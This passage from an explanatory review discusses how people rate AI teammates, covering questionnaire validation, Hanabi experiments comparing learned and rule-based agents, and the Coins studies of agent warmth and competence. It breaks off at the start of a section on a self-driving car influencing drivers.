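To validate the scales, the researchers first used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. The PCS items mostly formed one group. One item, about whether the agent realised that the two players had different approaches, fitted badly and left people unsure how to answer, so the researchers dropped it and kept 14. The one-group model still fitted poorly for the chatbot that added sources. For the TPS, three groups fitted better than one, though not always the three that the theory predicted. Hanabi players share a single goal, so they had little to put aside, and the two items about putting one's own goals aside tended to vary separately from the rest in the Hanabi data.

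The next check was reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer the items of a scale consistently. Alpha averaged 0.93 for the PCS, 0.91 for the TPS items about the team, 0.77 for those about the partner and 0.55 for those about the self. A value as high as 0.93 is usually a good sign, but it could also mean that people form one overall judgment and repeat it across all 14 items.

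The researchers then compared the scales with existing ones. PCS scores correlated most strongly with perceived competence (0.74 on average) and less with warmth (0.57) and usefulness (0.53). They had predicted this order but expected the correlations with warmth and usefulness to be weaker. They point out that filling in all the questionnaires in one sitting may have inflated the correlations. A general liking for the agent could also have inflated them.

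Finally, they tested whether the scales could tell good partners from bad ones. Each of the 94 Hanabi players had two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent whose rules came from human play, and two with an RL agent. The average ratings were:

| Scale (1–6) | Human | Rule-based agent | RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| TPS: team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| TPS: partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
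| TPS: self | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

On the PCS, the RL agent scored about 1.2 standard deviations below each of the others. The human beat the rule-based agent by only 0.23, and their difference on the TPS as a whole was not statistically significant. Individual items can help a developer see what went wrong. The RL agent fell furthest behind on dependability, scoring 2.1 against the rule-based agent's 4.0.

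The result is good evidence that the scales can detect a bad partner but weak evidence about RL in general. The RL agent had learned Hanabi by playing with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner usually play worse with anyone else. The small advantage of human partners is also uncertain. After the games but before the questionnaires, the researchers told participants whether their partner had been a person or a machine, so some may have rated the machine lower for being a machine. That cannot explain the gap between the two artificial agents.

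It is also unclear how much the scales measure beyond what the score already reflects. Attig and colleagues have not yet linked their ratings to task performance or error rates. If teams with the RL agent lost more often, people may have rated it badly simply because they lost. To find out, researchers would need to compare agents that score about equally well, like the imitator and its rival in the study by Wang and colleagues.

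### Are opinions effects?

There is a case for ignoring ratings altogether, because what people say about an agent can differ from how it affected them. They may be polite to the experimenter, or impressed because the technology is new. They may also enjoy an agent that does all the work and learn nothing from it.

People are also unreliable judges of their own part. In the Hanabi study, they rated their own contribution at about 4.6 whichever partner they had. With the RL agent, those who thought it less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (correlation −0.36). Participants in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* gave high ratings for familiarity and learning, which suggests they grew more comfortable with the robot over repeated trials, but they did not need significantly fewer turns or succeed significantly more often in later trials.

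The main reply is that people's opinions of an agent determine whether they keep using it. This is plausible, but none of the four Overcooked papers tested it by checking whether participants chose to play with the agent again.

A better reply is that some social effects are feelings, and a rating is the most direct evidence of a feeling. If a person says that an agent frustrated them, a log showing that the game went smoothly does not prove them wrong. Ratings are much weaker evidence of what people will do or what they have learned, so researchers should observe behaviour to measure those effects. The objection is therefore a good reason to use other measures alongside ratings, but not to drop ratings.

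Some of the problems are easy to fix. Kang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both hid which method had produced each agent, so participants could not favour the researchers' own. Wang and colleagues also collected 144 written comments, which can reveal things the scale items don't cover. Attig and colleagues recommend piloting a scale by asking people how confident they are in each answer, then considering whether to drop the items they are unsure about.

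The short time people spend with an agent is harder to fix. Playing time in these studies ranges from about a minute per game to under two hours in total. With simulated partners, the agent built by Wang and colleagues kept improving over roughly its first 15 episodes, so people who played only eight rounds may have rated it before it had fully adapted to them. Their feelings about the agent may also change with more play, as the novelty wears off or they learn to work around an irritating habit.

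Few studies follow the same partners for weeks. The Tesla drivers rated a system from their everyday lives, but they rated it only once. Attig and colleagues say none of their studies examined a long-term partnership. They suggest having people rate an agent after every episode over a longer period, which would show whether a good first impression predicts a lasting sense of being a team.

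## Moves a partner cannot read: the Hanabi experiments

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found that people rated one agent far below another that scored just as well, so something other than the score must have bothered them. Four of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment to find out which properties of an agent make people like or dislike it as a teammate.

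### Why hints need interpreting

In two-player Hanabi, each player has a hand of five cards, visible only to the partner. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players may communicate only through hints about colour or rank, and each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens. The team gets a token back whenever someone discards a card or completes a stack with a 5.

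Hints are scarce. After the deal, 40 cards remain in the deck, and each player gets one more turn once it is empty, so the two players can play or discard at most 42 cards. A perfect game uses 25 of those for plays, which leaves 17 discards. Each discard earns back one hint token, so with the eight starting tokens and five more for playing the 5s, the team can give at most 30 hints. Identifying the colour and rank of 25 cards, one card at a time, would take 50.

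Some hints cover several cards, and players don't always need to know both things about a card (at the start of the game, any 1 is safe to play). Strong teams also rely on conventions, which let a hint mean more than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who agree to reveal a card's colour only if it is playable, so that "green" also means "play this". Bard and colleagues point out that a convention also gives meaning to the absence of a signal. A player who gets no colour hint may conclude that none of their cards is playable, so a partner who follows a different convention can mislead them without giving any hint.

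Legibility is how easily a partner can read the agent's intention from its actions. It matters a lot in Hanabi because a player has to work out why the partner chose a particular hint, then act on that conclusion without seeing the card. Intentions are easier to read in Overcooked, where a player can see where the other cook is heading.

### Equal scores, unequal ratings

The 2021 study compared two agents. One was trained with Other-Play, the method that discourages private codes by relabelling the colours. The other, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote. When playing with copies of themselves, the Other-Play agent averages 24.1 points out of 25 and SmartBot averages 23.0. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners and SmartBot's design was not. Hu and colleagues,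 who invented Other-Play, had concluded that it produces agents that can play with humans.

Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. About half started with each agent, and nobody knew which was which. After every game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they answered eight questions comparing the two agents. The highest scorer won an extra $50, which gave participants an incentive to score well.

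The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). If the agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were equally good, since the sample was small and luck in the cards varied from game to game.

The direct comparisons were much less balanced. Participants preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also rated it as more reliable, better at playing and better at understanding the game. All seven differences were statistically significant. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear winner, and participants' comments indicated that when they found Other-Play undemanding, it was often because they had become frustrated and given up on working with it.

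The preferences of the players with the best results suggest that people did not simply blame the agent they had lost with. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, one of them twice, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. The table also includes the player with the highest combined score.

| Player | Three games with Other-Play (maximum 75) | Three games with SmartBot | Preferred agent |
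|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 24 with Other-Play | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, strongest rating |
| Reached 24 with Other-Play | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, strongest rating |
| Reached 24 with Other-Play | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, strongest rating |
| Highest combined score | 68 | 54 | SmartBot, one step below strongest |

Practice does not explain these results either. Scores generally rose from the first set of games to the second, but three of these four people played with Other-Play first.

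The ratings after each game also suggest that people judged the agent separately from the result. People agreed slightly more that "this game went well" when the score was higher (correlation 0.28), but their agreement that the agent was playing poorly did not correlate significantly with the score.

An article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, describes some players' reactions. One said the stress of the agent's bad play gave them a headache. Another thought the rule-based agent was dumb but workable, while the learned one knew the rules but didn't play like part of a team. The article says all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, but the paper reports only that the group's average preference differed significantly from neutral.

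The result does not seem specific to this pair of agents, since Attig and colleagues also found that Hanabi players rated a learned agent far below a rule-based one. But two comparisons are too few to tell whether people dislike learned agents in general or just these two.

### Why experts were harsher

Siu and colleagues asked participants to rate their Hanabi experience from 1 to 7. They counted the 19 who answered above 5 as experts and the other 10 as novices. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but experts rated Other-Play worse on five statements about how well the team was playing, its teamwork, whether each side understood the other, and the player's comfort. The gap was about 0.75 standard deviations for how well the team was playing and more than 1 for the other four statements.

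The researchers suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. As support, they note that more experienced players scored higher with SmartBot (correlation 0.25), while the correlation with Other-Play was not significant. But the Other-Play correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.19. The data fit a simpler explanation equally well, that experts notice strange moves that novices miss.

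The difference between novices and experts matters for anyone who tests an agent on beginners, because a study with only the 10 novices might have found little wrong with Other-Play. According to the laboratory's article, experts also gave up on the agent more often. Siu worries about this because the first users of an AI assistant in a demanding job are likely to be people with decades of experience. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the novice group was small and included people who rated themselves as high as 5 out of 7.

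### How a hint goes wrong

Other-Play assumes that the partner has also trained to play with strangers. Human players instead often agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong, but participants could do neither with the agent.

Other-Play still allows codes that treat all colours alike. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a common one, in which the agent gives a hint about a card's rank to tell its partner to play that card.

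Suppose the red stack has reached 2, the other stacks are empty, and a person holds the red 3. The agent hints "3". Another Other-Play agent would play the card immediately. The person knows only that it is a 3, and playing a 3 of any other colour would lose the team a life. A person who takes the hint literally would sensibly wait, so the hint is wasted. Now suppose the agent holds the red 3 and the person hints "red", meaning "play this". An agent trained with partners that hint ranks may leave the card alone or even discard it.

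*Off-Belief Learning* reports that an Other-Play agent averaged 22.81 points with a partner that used rank hints in this way, but only 4.05 with one that signalled mainly by colour. With a model trained to imitate human players, it averaged 8.55. The people in the 2021 study reached 24, much higher than these figures would suggest, presumably because they adapted to the agent.

### Eight agents and 241 people

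Comparing two agents can't isolate what people object to, because the agents differ in too many ways. Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) therefore had 241 people play with a selection from eight agents, including one that moved at random. Participants rated the teamwork and, during the game, could press a button to mark an agent's move as questionable.

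The researchers also measured how each agent behaved in games without people, then checked which measurements went with the ratings. It makes sense to leave out the random agent here. An agent that scores terribly and that everyone dislikes can create a strong correlation even if score and rating are unrelated among the competent agents. Without it, the correlations with the teamwork rating were:

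| Metric | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI score | Points that the person and the agent earned together | 0.203 |
| Score with unrelated agents | Points that the agent earned with other kinds of AI agent | 0.047 (not significant) |
| Instantaneous coordination | How strongly one player's action is linked to the partner's next action | 0.332 |

Instantaneous coordination is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

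I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here *a* is one player's action, *b* is the partner's next action, p(a, b) is how often the two occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs. For example, an agent might give colour hints half the time and rank hints the other half. If its partner always plays a card after a rank hint and always discards after a colour hint, the value is 1 bit. If the partner plays half the time whichever hint it gets, the value is 0.

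Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a metric accounts for. This is about 4% for the human-AI score, 0.2% for the score with unrelated agents and 11% for instantaneous coordination. Among the agents tested, the score with unrelated agents barely predicted whether people would find them good teammates, even though researchers often use games with unfamiliar AI partners as a substitute for games with people.

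Instantaneous coordination's lead over the human-AI score is less certain, because its 0.332 comes from fitting a curve, and a curve that includes the straight line as a special case always fits at least as well as the line. Instantaneous coordination also doesn't measure legibility directly. Two copies of an agent with a private code would respond to each other very consistently and score high, even though no person could understand them.

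### Throwing away a playable card

Other metrics counted moves that look irrational to anyone who knows the rules. Game theorists call an action dominated if some alternative is at least as good whatever the hidden facts are, and better in some cases. Discarding a card that the agent knows to be playable comes close to this, and it is clear how such a move could damage a partnership:

1. The red stack is at 2, and the agent holds a red 3. The person spends one token to hint "red" and another to hint "3". The agent now knows exactly what the card is.
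2. Playing it would add a point at no risk. The agent discards it instead, which brings back one token and earns nothing.
3. The deck has only one other red 3. If that one is gone too, nobody can play the red 3, 4 or 5, and the highest possible score drops from 25 to 22.
4. The person can't ask why. Perhaps the agent ignored the hints, or took them to mean something else, or has a plan. None of these is a reason to spend more tokens on it.
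5. The person stops giving useful hints, and the team loses the benefit of later hints as well as the card.

The discard sometimes does little harm. If the person holds the other red 3 and can play it next, the team still gets the point and has an extra token. But the team could have done equally well by playing the first copy and discarding the second. Discarding a playable 5 loses the point for good, because the deck has only one 5 of each colour, and playing it would have returned a token anyway.

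This matches a complaint from the 2021 study. After the Other-Play agent failed to act on several hints, one participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and later saw no point in continuing to work with it.

In the larger study, each additional percentage point in how often an agent discarded known-playable cards went with a teamwork rating about 9 points lower on the study's scale. Apart from the random agent, the agents did this between 0% and 0.5% of the time, so a full percentage point is twice the range that the researchers observed. If the relationship is a straight line, the agent among these that did it most often would be rated about 4.5 points lower than one that never did.

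These moves also seem too rare to explain the ratings by themselves, since many players would see few or none. An agent that occasionally discards a playable card probably makes other puzzling moves more often, and the discards may partly be a sign of those.

### Off-belief learning

Participants in the larger study rated agents trained with off-belief learning among the best teammates. These are RL agents, like the Other-Play agent, so people do not reject every partner that learned by trial and error. The 2021 study's contrast between "learned" and "rule-based" agents is therefore misleading as a general lesson.

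Off-belief learning prevents an agent from reading hidden meanings into its partner's moves. During training, the agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if the players had moved at random, but assumes that everyone will play sensibly from now on. A random player's hint reveals nothing about that player's intentions, so "green" means only that the card is green. In symbols, the agent values an action *a* after a history *h* as

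Q(a | h) = E [ R(s, a) + V₁(s′) ], with *s* drawn from B₀(h)

B₀(h) is what the agent would believe about the hidden cards if all earlier moves had been random, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and V₁(s′) is the expected return from the next state s′ if everyone follows the new policy. Because future partners will act sensibly, the agent still benefits from giving them useful facts. Developers can then repeat the process, up to level 4. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, so it can infer that a partner who gave a hint probably had a practical reason.

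Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but the light has no fixed meaning. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can quit for a small reward. Ordinary self-play agents make up a code for the light, and when separately trained agents were paired, they got 10 points in about half the cases and −10 in the rest. Off-belief agents removed the barrier, a signal any partner can understand, and reliably got 5 points instead of the maximum 10.

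The level 1 agent uses no conventions, yet it averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi when paired with a copy of itself, so literal hints achieve more than the limited number of hint tokens might suggest. Level 4 averaged 24.10 in self-play, practically the same as Other-Play's 24.14. But with the model that imitates people, level 4 averaged 16.76, nearly twice Other-Play's 8.55. An evaluation that used only self-play would not have shown this difference.

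The reward in off-belief learning is still the game score, with no term for trust or frustration. An agent whose reward leaves out the human partner therefore need not be an unpleasant teammate, if the training method also rules out codes that people can't read. But the agent's good ratings were a by-product, and developers who had looked only at its score with a copy of itself would have had no reason to choose it over Other-Play.

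The evidence on how well off-belief agents score with people is mixed. The level 4 off-belief agent averaged 21.04 points with the human-like stand-ins built by Dizdarević and colleagues, while an Other-Play agent averaged 13.91. The Other-Play agent's median was 19, so it did well in at least half its games and very badly in many of the others. But the stand-ins learned from players on a website who share a particular family of conventions, and other people may play differently. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which agents played with 21 people. The winner, Cyclone, averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an off-belief agent.

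Cyclone had trained with a model of Kantack's own decisions. It put about six times as much weight as that model did on getting its partner to play a playable card. It also relied less on the assumption that a hint singling out one card means "play it", because the human-like model was less careful about following that convention. Cyclone therefore learned to be clearer than its partner and to expect less clarity in return. Kantack reports only scores, so we don't know whether players liked how Cyclone played.

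### How much weight the correlations can bear

The larger study's many participants make its results about agents' behaviour look firmer than they are. Each agent has a single average for a metric such as instantaneous coordination, however many people played with it, so without the random agent the correlation rests on seven different values. More players would make the ratings more precise but would not add to those seven values, and one unusual agent could change the result considerably. The human-AI score doesn't have this problem because it varies from game to game.

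With so few agents, it is also hard to tell which property matters. An agent that never wastes a playable card may also give clearer hints, and people may care only about the hints. An experiment could separate the two by changing only an agent's discards. In the 2021 paper, Siu and colleagues suggested a similar change, a filter that blocks a learned agent's "obvious" mistakes. If people rated the filtered agent higher even when the score stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that those mistakes cause the dislike.

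The selection of agents was also limited, as it did not include the kind described by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. That kind of agent learns from records of human games and gets a bonus for choosing moves that people would be likely to make. They warn that an agent trained only to score well with an imitation of a person may exploit the imitation's quirks, and that real people may then quit because their partner seems to make no sense. The bonus is meant to prevent this. These agents did better than human experts when playing with unfamiliar people of varied skill, so it would be useful to know how people rate them.

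*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models at Hanabi. When a stronger and a weaker model played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each achieved with a copy of itself. Traditional RL agents often do far worse together than either does with its own copy. This suggests that private codes are less of a problem for language models. However, the games had no human players, and of the metrics compared, the score with other AI agents predicted people's ratings worst.

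Hanabi is an unusual test because players depend on each other at almost every turn and can't ask what a move meant, which makes an unreadable partner about as harmful as it could be. The same habits might matter much less in a task where people can talk to the agent or work around it. Siu and colleagues caution against generalising from the game, although they note that some people who played the video game Dota 2 alongside learned agents also complained about play they couldn't follow.

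The hope behind the larger study was that measurable behaviour could eventually help developers write rewards for agents that people like working with. Siu and colleagues doubt that they will find one general-purpose reward for collaboration. A penalty for discarding playable cards would be easy to add in Hanabi, but it would mean nothing in a kitchen or a conversation. Developers would have to find out separately which actions make people give up on a partner in those settings.

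## Whose side the agent seems to be on: the Coins experiments

In Hanabi and Overcooked, both players want the same score, so a person may find an agent's moves baffling but can still assume it shares their goal. In many everyday situations, such as haggling or driving in traffic, people can't assume this and have to judge whose interests the other side is pursuing. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied that judgment with 501 people playing Coins, a game in which each player can gain at the other's expense.

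### Shared and opposed interests

Two players walk around a small room where coins appear at random. Each player has a colour, and every coin matches one of the two. A player picks up a coin by stepping on it, with these payoffs:

| Coin | Study 1: player who takes it | Study 1: other player | Studies 2 and 3: player who takes it | Studies 2 and 3: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker's own colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
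| Other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

Suppose six red and six blue coins appear in a game with the study 1 payoffs. If both players take only their own colour, each scores 6. If the red player also takes three of the blue coins, red scores 9 and blue scores −3 (three points for the coins blue collected, minus two for each of the three it lost). If both take whatever is nearest and each ends up with three coins of each colour, both score 0. The players have the highest combined score when they leave each other's coins alone, but each can raise their own score by taking the other's. Social scientists call this a social dilemma.

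The later studies added 2 points to every payoff, because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. McKee and colleagues write that this preserves the dilemma, which is only partly true, because the change makes the conflict milder. In study 1, taking the other player's coin lowers the pair's combined score by one point. In studies 2 and 3, it raises the combined score by three points, and it is wasteful only if the owner would have collected the coin, which would have raised the score by five.

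### Four agents

McKee and colleagues wanted agents that differed in warmth and competence. They expected warmth to depend on how far an agent's goals line up with the partner's, so they varied a setting called social value orientation. It is an angle θ that sets how much the other player's reward counts in the agent's own:

U = r_self × cos θ + r_other × sin θ

Here U is what the agent learns to maximise, r_self is its own reward from the game, and r_other is the other player's reward (or the average of the other players' rewards, if there are several). Two of the agents had θ = 0°, which makes U equal to r_self. The other two had θ = 45°, which gives both players' rewards the same weight of about 0.71.

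With the study 1 payoffs, taking the other player's coin is worth 1 to an agent at 0°. At 45° it is worth 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × (−2) = −0.71, so the agent is better off leaving the coin alone. The value becomes negative above about 27°. The formula includes the other player's points but not how that player feels.

All the agents trained in self-play for 50 million steps. The selfish agents (0°) quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Their combined return stayed around zero, much like the third case in the twelve-coin example. The prosocial agents (45°) learned more slowly and picked up fewer coins, but their combined return was much higher.

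To vary competence, the researchers made one agent of each kind clumsy. In games with people, each action these two agents chose had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one. The other two agents made no such errors.

Both settings affected participants' ratings as intended. After each one-minute game, participants rated the other player on five-point scales for how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" it seemed. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. In study 1, prosocial agents scored about 1.8 points higher on warmth than selfish ones, and steady agents scored about 0.5 points higher on competence than clumsy ones.

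### Impressions predict preferences better than scores

In study 1, 101 participants each played 12 games, three with each agent, and earned $0.10 per point. Each agent kept the same colour throughout so that participants could recognise it. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. Study 2 used the same procedure with 99 people and the milder payoffs.

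In both studies, people preferred either prosocial agent to either selfish one. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one.

McKee and colleagues then compared three models for predicting a person's preferences. The first used only which agents the person was comparing, the second used the points the person had earned with each, and the third used the person's ratings of warmth and competence. The table gives each model's R², which is roughly the share of the variation in preferences that it accounts for. Study 3 tested a different kind of preference and uses another version of R², so its figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

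| Study | Which agents | Participant's score | Warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| 2 | 0.403 | 0.214 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.101 | 0.242 |

The ratings model has an advantage over the score model because it has two predictors rather than one. But it also fit better in all three studies on a measure that penalises extra predictors.

The score was a useful predictor in study 1, where the ratings improved on it only moderately. It predicted poorly in study 2, perhaps partly because of the payoffs. Study 2 added 2 points to every outcome, so a participant received 2 extra points whenever anyone picked up any coin. The score therefore partly reflected how many coins happened to appear, which has little to do with how the agent treated the participant.

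### Partner choice

Study 3 replaced the question about preferences with a decision. Each of 301 people played one game with one randomly chosen agent and rated it. They learned only afterwards that there would be a second game, which they could play alone or with the same agent. Biologists and economists call this partner choice, and they use it to study how people and animals cooperate.

The warmer people had found the agent, the more likely they were to play with it again. Each extra point of warmth on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.10. If one person had an even chance of returning to an agent, someone who rated it one point warmer would have a chance of about 68%.

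Partner choice addresses some of the doubts about questionnaires, in which people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, without consequence. In study 3, a participant who chose an unpleasant partner out of politeness had to spend another minute with it, and their pay depended on the result. In the journal version of the paper, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) acknowledge that this bias can still affect partner choice but argue that paying people by performance reduces it. They also see partner choice as a stand-in for adopting a technology, as when commuters try a few rides in a self-driving car before deciding whether to give up driving.

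The four recent Overcooked papers did not measure whether people would come back. McKee and colleagues measured this with only one extra question and one extra minute of play.

The choice is a limited measure of liking. Participants made it after a single minute with the agent, so it can't show whether a good impression lasts. The alternative was to play alone, and some people may prefer any company to none. People could also return to a considerate agent for the money, because under the study 3 payoffs a participant gains 2 points when the agent collects a coin of its own colour and nothing when it takes one of the participant's colour.

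### Guilt and anger

At the end of each study, participants described the agents in their own words. The selfish agents made some people furious. One participant reported feeling "anger and hatred towards this green character" and wanting to download the program's code to erase it. The same participant complained, correctly, that both players could have benefited by collecting their own colours. Another said that the agent almost seemed to be taunting them.

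The prosocial agents made some people feel guilty. One remembered the red player as too nice and wrote, "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another stole coins from an erratically moving agent because it was easy, and felt "kind of bad" about it.

McKee and colleagues note that this guilt conflicts with the argument in earlier research that people are "keen to exploit benevolent AI". The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the participant who stole from the erratic agent both exploited it and felt guilty. A score would reflect only the theft and count it in the participant's favour.

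The researchers picked these comments as illustrations, so they don't show how common such feelings were. Broader evidence came from a program that rates how positive a text is. In all three studies, people wrote more positively about the agents they had rated as warmer.

### Why competence did not help

When two agents seemed equally warm, people in studies 1 and 2 tended to prefer the one that seemed less competent, although McKee and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer agents that seemed both warm and competent. Each extra point of perceived competence multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 0.78 in study 1 and 0.81 in study 2. In study 3, perceived competence had no significant effect on whether people chose to play with the agent again (p = 0.88).

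One possible reason is that participants mistook selfishness for skill. In studies 1 and 2 they rated the selfish agents as more competent than the prosocial ones, although pairs of selfish agents had done much worse in training. The journal version suggests that the instructions may have made the game seem competitive, which would make grabbing every coin look like good play. It also suggests that people may see an incompetent partner as exceptionally warm. Clumsy agents did get slightly higher warmth ratings than steady ones in the first two studies.

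A simpler explanation is that competence makes a selfish agent more harmful to the person playing with it. A clumsy selfish agent takes fewer coins than a steady one, which would explain why people preferred it. If this is right, competence should make people like selfish agents less and prosocial agents more, or at least no less. The published models can't show this because they estimate a single effect of competence for all the agents.

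In studies 2 and 3, participants wrote slightly more positively about the agents they considered competent, so the result does not mean that people like incompetent agents. The experiments used only four agents in one game, and McKee and colleagues acknowledge that the negative effect may depend on the particular settings. Random errors in half of all moves are an unusual kind of incompetence, and people might be less forgiving of an agent that made the same mistake every time.

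### Do people just like the extra coins?

The effect of warmth may only reflect what participants earn. A prosocial agent leaves more of the participant's coins, so the participant earns more. People may like an agent because it makes them money, and call it warm for that reason.

In study 1, each extra point that a participant earned with one agent rather than another raised the odds of preferring that agent by 12%. To test whether warmth helped predict preference beyond score, McKee and colleagues put warmth, competence and score into the same model. They standardized all three, so each odds ratio below shows the effect of a change of one standard deviation.

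| Study | Warmth | Score | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 5.56 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.47 | Not significant |

Warmth had the largest effect in every study even with the score in the model, so warmth ratings reflected more than the points earned. The evidence on competence is weaker. The main text of the 2022 paper states that competence still predicted people's choices in study 3 after including the score, but its appendix reports no significant effect (p = 0.44), and the journal version corrects the text.

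These regressions rule out the simplest form of the explanation, that warmth measures the same thing as the participant's score, but people may still have been responding to the coins. The score is a noisy measure of how the agent treated the participant, because it also depends on the participant's skill and on where the coins appeared. The number of the participant's coins that the agent took would be a more direct measure, but the models don't include it. Warmth could therefore be picking up part of the effect of how the agent treated the participant.

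Participants also had only a rough idea of their scores, because the screen listed the three most recent coins that either player had collected but no running total. A person who had just lost several coins might feel cheated, rate the agent as cold and prefer another, even if their total was fairly good. The warmth rating would then predict the preference better than the score would, even though the lost coins had caused both the rating and the preference.

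Another problem is that the same person gave both the ratings and the preference, minutes apart at most. Someone who disliked an agent for any reason, such as jerky movements, might also rate it low on warmth. Study 3 reduces this problem because participants rated the agent before they knew they would have a choice, so they could not have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice. They could still have chosen to fit the ratings they had just given.

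The experiments establish that the social value orientation itself made a difference. In study 3, each person met a randomly assigned agent, and people were more willing to return to the prosocial ones. It is less clear whether this was because the agent seemed to mean well or because it left their coins alone.

The effect of an agent's apparent motives is hard to separate from the effect of the coins it takes, because the only way to be kind in Coins is to leave the other player's coins alone. If only the coins matter, developers could predict whether people will want an agent from a good measure of its partner's payoff. If apparent motives matter too, people could respond very differently to two agents that take the same number of their partners' coins. An experiment could test this by comparing an agent that deliberately avoids the participant's coins with one that misses just as many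 by accident.

### Warmth before any play

Later studies have mostly tested warmth in other settings rather than repeating the Coins experiments. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), 400 US participants each read a short description of another player, without seeing that player act, and then decided how many of 10 tokens to send. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the other player could choose how much to return, so the number of tokens sent measures trust.

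The description called the other player either a human or an AI agent. It also presented them either as a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant, or as an "opponent" who wanted what was best for themselves, and rated their skill at 1 or 10 out of 10. The average number of tokens sent was:

| Description | To a human | To an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Partner (high warmth) | 6.31 | 6.32 |
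| Opponent (low warmth) | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Warmth mattered about twice as much for AI agents as for humans, although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that it would matter more for humans. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.04), while the overall effect of warmth is very clear (p < 0.001).

Nobody had played with the other player yet, so gratitude for past gains can't explain the result. Expected gains could still explain it, because a player who wants what is best for you is likely to send more tokens back, and people may trust that player in order to earn more. The experiment shows that stated motives are enough to change how people treat an agent, but not that people care about motives apart from what they stand to gain.

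In this game, people sent more tokens to players with a high skill rating (5.56) than to those with a low one (4.89). The effect did not depend significantly on whether the player was a partner or an opponent, which counts against the idea that people value skill only in those who are on their side. However, the other player only decides how much to give back, so it is not obvious what skill means here, and participants may have read the rating in different ways.

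Other work suggests that people form these impressions of AI outside Coins too. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants. In one, 99 people wrote freely about systems such as Siri and AlphaGo. Without being asked about either, they devoted about 9% of what they wrote to warmth and 11% to competence. People also saw systems as warmer when the systems' interests matched those of humans. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, judgments of warmth and competence predicted whether people would cooperate with an RL agent. *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues) likewise reports that both judgments predict how receptive people are to an AI teammate.

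According to *Warmth and Competence in Human-AI Agent Interactions*, both traits affect trust, but people generally consider them less important in AI agents than in humans. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found the reverse for warmth when they measured what people did with their tokens. Both results could be true if people underestimate how much an agent's apparent motives influence them.

The 2026 review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites the Coins experiments as evidence that warmth and competence are both associated with people's choices about whether to keep interacting with an artificial partner. This is correct for warmth, but competence had no significant effect on that choice. Where competence did affect preferences, it made people favor the agent less.

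## How agents change what their partners do

Some of the Hanabi players gave up on working with the Other-Play agent, so their behavior as teammates changed over the course of play. Milder versions of this happen whenever people play repeatedly with an agent. The person adapts to what the agent does, and the agent's next score comes from a game with the adapted person. If the agent is still learning, its training data come from those games too. A developer who looks only at the score can't tell how much of it comes from the agent and how much from the person's adjustments.

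### Drivers who stopped giving way

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how long a self-driving car could keep influencing people in a driving simulation. At each moment, the car's reward was

r = −v − 10 × C

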